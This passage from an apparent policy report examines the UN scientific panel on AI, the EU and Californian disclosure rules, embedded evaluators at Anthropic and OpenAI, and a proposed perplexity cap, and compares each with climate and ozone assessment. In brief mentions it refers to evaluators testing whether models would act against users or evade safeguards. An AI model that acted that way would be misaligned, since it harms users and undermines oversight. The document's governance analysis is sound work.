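According to Oweke, developing countries asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Developed countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. A country with no large AI company and few AI researchers has little influence over the field except through its government, so the developing countries' request was not necessarily an attempt to control the science.

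Both sides wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, which funds much AI research, but Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big US technology company. Governments were also wary of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and responsibilities, and tried to limit its role to administrative support.

The method for choosing members changed during the talks. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that works on human rights and technology, welcomed an early draft that proposed an independent committee to help oversee appointments. The next draft gave states more control. In the final version, the Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appoints the members.

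Both groups accepted that compromise in August 2025 but valued different things in it. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" and asked for help building poorer countries' own AI expertise. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

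The consensus broke down over appointing the members. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

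Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate asked the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

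The General Assembly can decide by majority, so the United States could not block the panel. In the IPCC, by contrast, a few governments have held up the timetable for years. Two Americans serve on the panel even though their government voted against it. But most of the companies whose data the panel needs are American, and the panel cannot count on the US government to help it get that data.

### Where the first report gets its evidence

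The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has 58 pages and 386 references. It covers much that the 2026 Safety Report left out, including schools, farming, human rights and children's safety. Some of its most useful evidence concerns languages that AI companies have neglected. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", errors that an average benchmark score in English would not show.

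The panel took its trend data from the same few sources as the Safety Report. Its first chart adapts benchmark data from Epoch AI, which also supplied the data for the panel's charts of overall capability and of industry spending and revenue. The capability chart includes METR's time horizons.

In the panel's benchmark chart, the best result on FrontierMath rises from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel gives these figures without mentioning that OpenAI funded the benchmark. On a test of graduate-level science, the best models now answer about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On the next page, the panel warns of saturation in a growing number of tests.

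Its main claim about agents comes from time horizons. The panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can accomplish has doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, it expects agents soon to complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The arithmetic supports "soon". Starting from METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, agents would reach a 40-hour working week in seven months at the faster rate and in a year at the slower one:

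doubling every 4 months: 12 × 2^(7/4) = about 40 hours

doubling every 7 months: 12 × 2^(12/7) = about 39 hours

But the forecast went beyond 16 hours, the longest horizon METR's tasks could reliably measure. The panel's executive summary and the caption of its chart also omit the 50% success rate.

The same caption describes time horizons as a measure of the "complexity" of tasks, although METR measures how long the tasks take people. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) then reported that AI "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months. The difference between length and complexity matters because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a longer task is not always much harder for AI.

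Another figure lost its qualifications as it was repeated. In the main text, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest *known* AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. The executive summary drops the word "known". In a chart caption, the United States has close to 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. At the launch, a journalist asked the co-chairs about two countries that controlled roughly 90% of it.

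The panel also writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. The only source for this claim is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Outside reviewers would probably have caught some of these errors. A month of public comment would have made the panel miss its July deadline but caused few other problems.

The panel knows that much of its evidence comes from interested parties. It warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel takes this point from the Safety Report, so the two assessments do not independently confirm it.

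### What the panel says nobody knows

In its last chapter the panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive
- how AI will affect jobs, especially for people starting their careers
- how far AI increases the risk of criminals or terrorists making chemical or biological weapons
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses, since no standard exists for measuring and reporting this
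- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws, standards and voluntary commitments on AI work in practice
- how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in society

The list of gaps is frank and would help a research funder decide where to spend money. Almost all of it concerns AI's effects. It does not include developers' control of test data, although companies' records of electricity use or of how people use their products would make several of the gaps easier to fill.

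The panel is not always so cautious. Earlier in the report, it cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others. It also cites Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies also differed in their methods and in the groups of workers they covered. An IPCC author would struggle to justify more than low confidence in the panel's conclusion.

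### The dispute over independence

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for failing to show that the panel is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They did not allege that anyone had influenced the findings. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

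The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The IPCC keeps its authors' disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its members' disclosures and to have a similar committee that can exclude members from topics in which they have an interest. This seems a modest request, given that technology companies employ four of the members.

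It is fairly clear that governments cannot filter the panel's text. The UN states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the panel wrote that it had full discretion over the content. UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. Governments can still influence the panel in other ways, because they appoint its members and can change its mandate.

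The panel describes its task as documenting consensus and disagreement among scientists. Its first report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this obscures disagreements that readers need to see. They propose that the panel publish how it reaches conclusions, present rival views where members cannot agree, and use defined terms for confidence.

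Ressa had in effect answered this at the launch. With 40 scientists from different backgrounds, she said, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". This defends the panel against charges of alarmism, but it also implies that readers see only what survived the negotiation. Nor does it quite fit the disclaimer, under which members need not fully endorse the text. Brysse and colleagues saw a similar tendency towards restraint among climate scientists, and on this panel it arose without any government taking part.

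The Umeå group suspects the opposite bias. It thinks the report gives too much space to catastrophic risks from frontier models and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of some prominent members. The report has long passages on discrimination, deepfakes and harm to children, so the complaint about coverage is only partly fair. But the panel has not explained how it ranks topics. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) raised the same question about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asking why the panel had chosen that incident over the others available.

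Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI because it describes systems that perceive, learn and act but doesn't mention the people who build them. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but he worries that governments will copy the definition into their own policies without the rest of the panel's account.

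### How much say governments should have

Before the panel existed, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that a single body would struggle to combine broad political backing with fast, rigorous work on advanced AI. They suggested a UN process alongside an independent scientific report. That is roughly what now exists, but the panel and the report share a leader and much of their data, so governments get less of a second opinion than the plan implied.

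Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), identified forming scientific consensus as a missing step between producing evidence and acting on it. The UN panel is an attempt to form that consensus. Its success depends partly on whether outsiders can see how its members reached agreement, so the missing rules matter more than they might for an ordinary expert committee.

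The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that working groups report every six months and publish preliminary drafts as soon as the group had approved them. This would have opened the process earlier, letting governments and scientists object to a draft without having a veto over the final text. The panel has adopted part of this idea by publishing its September brief before editing, but it has not promised to answer comments on the brief.

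### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so delegates had only five days to study the report. The UN's page has the full text in English and French, but only the executive summary in the other four official languages.

The resolution gave the Geneva dialogue a smaller role than Ressa suggested at the launch, when she told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". It provided for a presentation of the panel's annual report, speeches and thematic discussions over at most two days, followed by a summary written by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. It did not call for governments to endorse the findings or adopt any rules. The report could give delegates a common starting point, but the meeting had no procedure for turning findings into commitments. Governments did that with the IPCC's findings when they wrote its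 figures for 1.5°C into the Glasgow Climate Pact.

A more formal opportunity comes in 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May. The co-chairs of that meeting will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation, during which the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues and on what terms. Developing countries could then ask again for the link to governments that they failed to get in 2025.

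## Attempts to open AI companies' private data

The UN panel and the Safety Report can ask AI companies for data but cannot demand it. Regulators can demand it, at least in Europe and California. In 2026, two of the leading developers also let outside evaluators work in their offices. How much of what regulators and evaluators see becomes public depends on the kind of data.

| Data | Who outside the company sees it | What the public gets |
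|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, such as computing power and datasets | The EU's AI Office, on request; a few evaluators | A broad summary of the training data, seldom the computing power |
| Internal test results | The AI Office; evaluators inside some companies | Results the companies select, and evaluators' redacted reports |
| Unreleased models | A few evaluators; California gets summaries of risk assessments | Evaluators' conclusions, where their agreements allow |
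| Usage | Hardly anyone | Reports the companies write themselves |
| Incidents | The AI Office and California's emergency office | Companies' own announcements and, from 2027, a yearly Californian summary |

### What the law makes companies disclose

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each one, including the training compute and energy used. They must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it asks. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act presumes that such a model could cause large-scale harm. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

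The AI Office can therefore obtain the figure that Epoch AI can sometimes only estimate to within a factor of 30. But officials must protect trade secrets under the Act, which does not require them to publish the figure.

Developers do have to publish a summary of their training data. On the Commission's template, they report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so today's frontier models probably all fall in the top band, which has no upper limit.

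A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Before releasing one of the most powerful models, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and test results. The public gets a summary at most, without commercially sensitive details. Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure and within ten if someone has died.

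California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

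Both laws usefully make companies put claims in writing that a regulator can later hold against them, but neither produces trend data. Each developer chooses its own tests and describes the results in its own way, so a reader cannot compare two companies or follow one quantity over time. Under the climate convention, governments calculate emissions by a common method and the results are public. A regulator could do the same with training compute, since it can already ask for the figures.

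### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers had seen unreleased models before 2026, and OpenAI has given them early versions since GPT-4. But they usually saw only what the company sent them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic had the right to stop its publication.

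Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a much closer arrangement on 15 October. It makes METR an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, because some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six-person METR team has company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

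A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares two of their agreements with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
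| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |

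All three groups can say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text, and that Transluce will list the access requests that OpenAI declined.

The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an independent check.

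Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's agreement did at least allow it to disclose the narrowing, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

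### What METR could and could not tell the public

The Anthropic arrangement has already produced a result. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic except free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

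METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

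Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but it also means the public is least likely to see the evidence that reveals the most about the pace of progress.

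The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that nobody outside the company could have known about. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

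Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take back any powers it has, and that its people are too close to the company socially to count as independent by an accountant's standards. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, which handles financial conflicts better than social ones. But METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, and it mentioned the redactions in the first paragraph of its report, which an evaluator that wanted only to please its host would be unlikely to do.

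More fundamentally, nobody has settled what evaluators should measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Bank examiners check accounts against shared rules, but evaluators inside an AI company have to use their judgement. Other researchers can dispute that judgement only if they see the evidence behind it.

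METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looks more like the start of a series. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. If the four companies answered the same questions at regular intervals, their answers would show change over time, but METR would still be the only group able to check them.

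### Usage reports

Companies voluntarily publish some of what they know about how people use AI. For its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, Anthropic uses an AI model to sort conversations with Claude by type of work, so that staff don't have to read them, and publishes the resulting tables. In September 2025 economists at OpenAI and Harvard, led by Aaron Chatterji, published a similar study of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in a year.

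Outsiders can reanalyse the tables but cannot draw a new sample of conversations or check how the model sorted them. The two companies' figures are also hard to combine. Anthropic's first report classified 37% of conversations as computer and mathematical work, while about 4% of the ChatGPT messages concerned programming. Claude attracts more programmers, but the companies also used different categories, and OpenAI left out business accounts. No one can separate these effects without the underlying conversations, which both companies have good privacy reasons to withhold.

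### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026 OpenAI published a number it had tracked privately for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a measure all developers could share, and accepted that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from its main dataset. Researchers give the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each correct token before seeing it. Then:

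loss = −(sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ number of tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, but The Rupture Brief notes that their essay named no outside verifier.

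Two days after the series was released, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to fit a trend to the 13 models OpenAI had listed. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years, but at the new rate it would take less than five months.

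Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports doubts about whether OpenAI had corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and notes that the test used a small amount of text. Outsiders can reanalyse the published points, but they cannot make new measurements or see the text the models had to predict, because it comes from OpenAI's private code.

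Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, measured on its private code, and raised several objections to a limit based on loss alone. The two companies' curves are not on the same scale. They would differ even on identical text, because Anthropic's models split words into more tokens (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the companies would still need a common text.

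Kaplan's other main objection, which is harder to address, is that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 reached 149 with roughly the same loss. A limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

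Outsiders have been able to test that objection on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of such models on several kinds of text. Models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the overall rate for open-weight models (95% range: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which is uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Ivanov's measurements, but outsiders can't repeat those made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

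Perplexity is the best candidate so far for a checkable series of measurements from inside the companies, because it is one quantity with an exact definition. Embedded evaluators could run the same text through every company's models and publish the loss per character. The text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it. The public would therefore depend on the evaluators, roughly as carbon dioxide stations depend on NOAA's reference gases. A second evaluator could check the first one's results using a different text.

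### How the ozone treaty used company experts

The governments behind the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem in the late 1980s, because the people who knew whether industry could replace ozone-destroying chemicals mostly worked for the companies that made or used them. Governments put many of these people on the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its specialist committees. The treaty originally required a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1998. In 1989 the panel's forerunner concluded that a cut of at least 95% was technically feasible by 2000, and the next year governments agreed to phase out these CFCs completely by then.

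The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests every year, including who pays for their work on the panel. The treaty's secretariat publishes these declarations, while the UN's AI panel does not publish those of its members. Members with a conflict of interest must stay out of the work it affects, and reports must include minority views. The code of conduct bars members from profiting from non-public information they learn through the panel.

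Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, credits much of its success to this panel. It included people from companies that made the chemicals and from companies that wanted to stop using them, so if an expert exaggerated the difficulty of a substitute, someone who had tried it could contradict them. Critics point to methyl bromide, a pesticide that rich countries were supposed to give up by 2005. The treaty allowed exemptions where farmers had no feasible alternative, and that year the United States obtained one for more than a third of its former use. The sociologist Brian Gareau argued that the process relied too heavily on growers' own evidence about what the alternatives would cost them. Environmental groups also complained that chemical companies had steered the search for substitutes towards HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

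The panel gave governments informed judgements, and governments had to trust its members much as readers now have to trust METR. Under a separate arrangement that began in the 1970s, the main Western manufacturers of CFCs sent their production and sales figures to an accounting firm, which kept each company's figures confidential and published the totals. Atmospheric scientists used the totals to estimate emissions, then compared the estimates with measurements of the air. The totals became less complete as production moved to companies in Asia that did not take part.

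Developers could report training compute in the same way, but there are so few frontier companies that each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a lot about its rivals.

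## Where the comparison with climate holds and where it fails

Critics of "an IPCC for AI" usually object that AI companies keep their data private, that the technology changes too fast and that too much money is at stake. Climate science has faced versions of all three problems, and its history helps show how serious each one is. Nobody has agreed what to measure in AI or how a measurement relates to harm, which is a fourth problem that climate science has not faced.

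### Private data

Hadrien Pouget, who had proposed pairing a UN process with an independent scientific report, raised the first objection to the comparison in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (2024). The IPCC and similar bodies rely mostly on public and academic research, which helps to keep them objective, but in AI, industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and academia only 15. The share of people with new AI doctorates who stayed in academia also fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% by 2022, when more than 70% went into industry. By 2025 the private sector was producing 91% of notable models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A panel that avoided industry research would miss much of the evidence and many of the people able to judge it.

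Even a company report without redactions can be hard to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic had made no redactions that it asked METR to comment on, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, an opportunity that ordinary readers did not have.

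Climate scientists also worked for years with data they could not publish, as the dispute over the Climatic Research Unit's station records showed. The IPCC still made a sound assessment, finding a human influence on the climate 26 years before open sharing became the rule for weather services.

The restrictions on thermometer readings from weather services did limited damage because neighbouring stations and ships recorded the same warming, and their records could replace most of the missing readings. People outside Anthropic who want to test an unreleased Anthropic model have no such substitute.

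Some AI data has substitutes. Outsiders can photograph data centres and test any model that is on sale. But they have no substitute for a company's training records or the inner workings of a closed model. For example, researchers have trained programs to predict from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. According to the United Nations report, independent testers could check such a program on a closed model only if the developer gave them deeper access.

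Some of the missing data does not exist even inside the companies, so forcing them to disclose their records would not provide it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot see how people use it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the paper based on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, reports that public databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

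Private data does set AI apart from climate, but governments can reduce the difference. They could open weather data by agreement because public agencies owned most of it. With AI, they have to compel disclosure, as the EU and California have begun to do, or find an intermediary that companies will trust. Workshop participants suggested NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model because it began as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. Embedded evaluators are so far the closest thing to an outside check on unreleased models.

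### How quickly published figures age

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a full assessment. Pouget noted that it took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report. At the time of Pouget's comment, some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years.

The table tracks two published figures on AI. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, written by experts in over 100 fields to be hard for general-purpose models. Its scores come from the UN panel; *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the leaders of the Safety Report; and Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

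| Figure | Date | Value | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | United Nations | Top score |
| | Later in 2025 | about 25% | Transformer | Leading systems |
| | July 2026 | 45% | United Nations | Top score, 16 months after the 8% |
| | November 2026 | 74.2% | Anthropic | One model, using tools |
| Weekly users | February 2026 | at least 700 million | Bengio and colleagues | "Leading AI systems" |
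| | July 2026 | over 1 billion | United Nations | "Conversational AI" |

The exam score rose ninefold in 22 months, less than a third of an IPCC cycle. But the last score is not directly comparable with the 45% before it, because Anthropic tested its own model and let it use tools, which can help a model look up facts or do calculations. Some of the increase may be due to the tools. The starting point is also uncertain. Transformer gives the score at the beginning of 2025 as about 5%, which would make the rise to 45% ninefold, whereas from 8% it is less than sixfold.

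The two user figures are even harder to compare. Bengio and colleagues gave a minimum for "leading AI systems", while the UN panel counted users of "conversational AI", which may include more products. UN News repeated the billion figure without a definition. Treating the two numbers as a series would give growth of at least 43% in five months, but some of that could come from the change in wording.

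Even a month's delay in reporting can now matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier. In that August report, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 54.8%.

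Climate figures go out of date too. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C shrinks every year, but other researchers update the main indicators annually, so governments do not have to wait for the next IPCC report to learn by how much. A slow assessment is tolerable when measurements are published quickly and anyone can look them up.

Some findings about AI also last longer than others. Exam scores from early 2025 no longer show what the best models can do, but warnings about leaked answers are still relevant. Effects on the economy may take years to appear. According to the United Nations report, electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. If AI spreads in a similar way, a careful review every few years would suit its economic effects quite well but would be far too infrequent for exam scores.

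Assessors can also tell readers which way an old figure is likely to be wrong. The UN panel cited a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but had less success on eight-hour tasks. It warned that the results were a lower bound, since models had improved after the test.

Workshop participants generally agreed that experts should update their estimates of risk when the evidence changes substantially, not only on fixed dates. *Open Problems* suggests triggers such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. The UN panel can already respond to such events with its thematic briefs. AI develops too quickly for the IPCC's timetable, and probably for line-by-line approval of every update, but experts can still assess it.

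### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in what people believe about their products. According to the United Nations report, the annualised revenue of the leading ones is more than $70 billion in 2026, up from about $2 billion in 2023. University climate scientists had no product to sell, but oil companies had enormous sums at stake in climate science, and at least one of them did its own climate research.

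Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), tested how good that work was. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers published from 1985 to 2003 contained global temperature projections they could test, 16 in total. Company scientists produced 12 of these projections with models they had built or run, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

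The researchers digitised the old graphs and compared each projection with the average of five temperature records, generally from the year of publication to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if its warming trend matched the observed one within the statistical margin of error. They then repeated the test using the warming for a given amount of extra heat trapped in the atmosphere, so that a good climate model would not fail just because someone had guessed future emissions wrongly.

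Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some graphs contained several emissions scenarios, so the researchers also counted each graph or table once. By that count, 10 out of 12 passed the first test and nine passed the second. Depending on the test and the way of counting, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming a decade, give or take 0.04°C, in line with what government and university scientists were projecting.

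Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100% means perfect agreement with later observations, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming the temperature would not change. The company's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the emissions scenario.

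The company's scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions.

The study is limited to documents that had become public, and two of its three authors had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so much of this knowledge was never secret. Still, anyone can repeat the comparison, because the documents and the temperature records are both available. Commercial interests were present in climate science, but they did not stop it from producing reliable evidence.

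### Companies that make what they measure

ExxonMobil's public statements may have delayed action on climate change, but they could not alter the evidence. The company sold fuel and had no control over anyone's access to the atmosphere, and university and government scientists had reached the same conclusion as its memos without relying on them.

An AI company makes the models that others want to measure, decides which ones outsiders can test and when, and often designs the tests. Leading developers have also set risk thresholds above which they restrict a model's release. The United Nations report notes that the companies define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

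Readers will also find it harder to guess which way an AI company's figures might be biased. An oil company stood to lose from strong evidence of warming, so readers could reasonably treat any warming it admitted to as a minimum. An AI company can gain by overstating what its models can do or by understating the risks, and the two aims can conflict over a single result. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software is both a better product and a better weapon. Readers therefore cannot correct for any bias by adjusting all of a company's figures in one direction.

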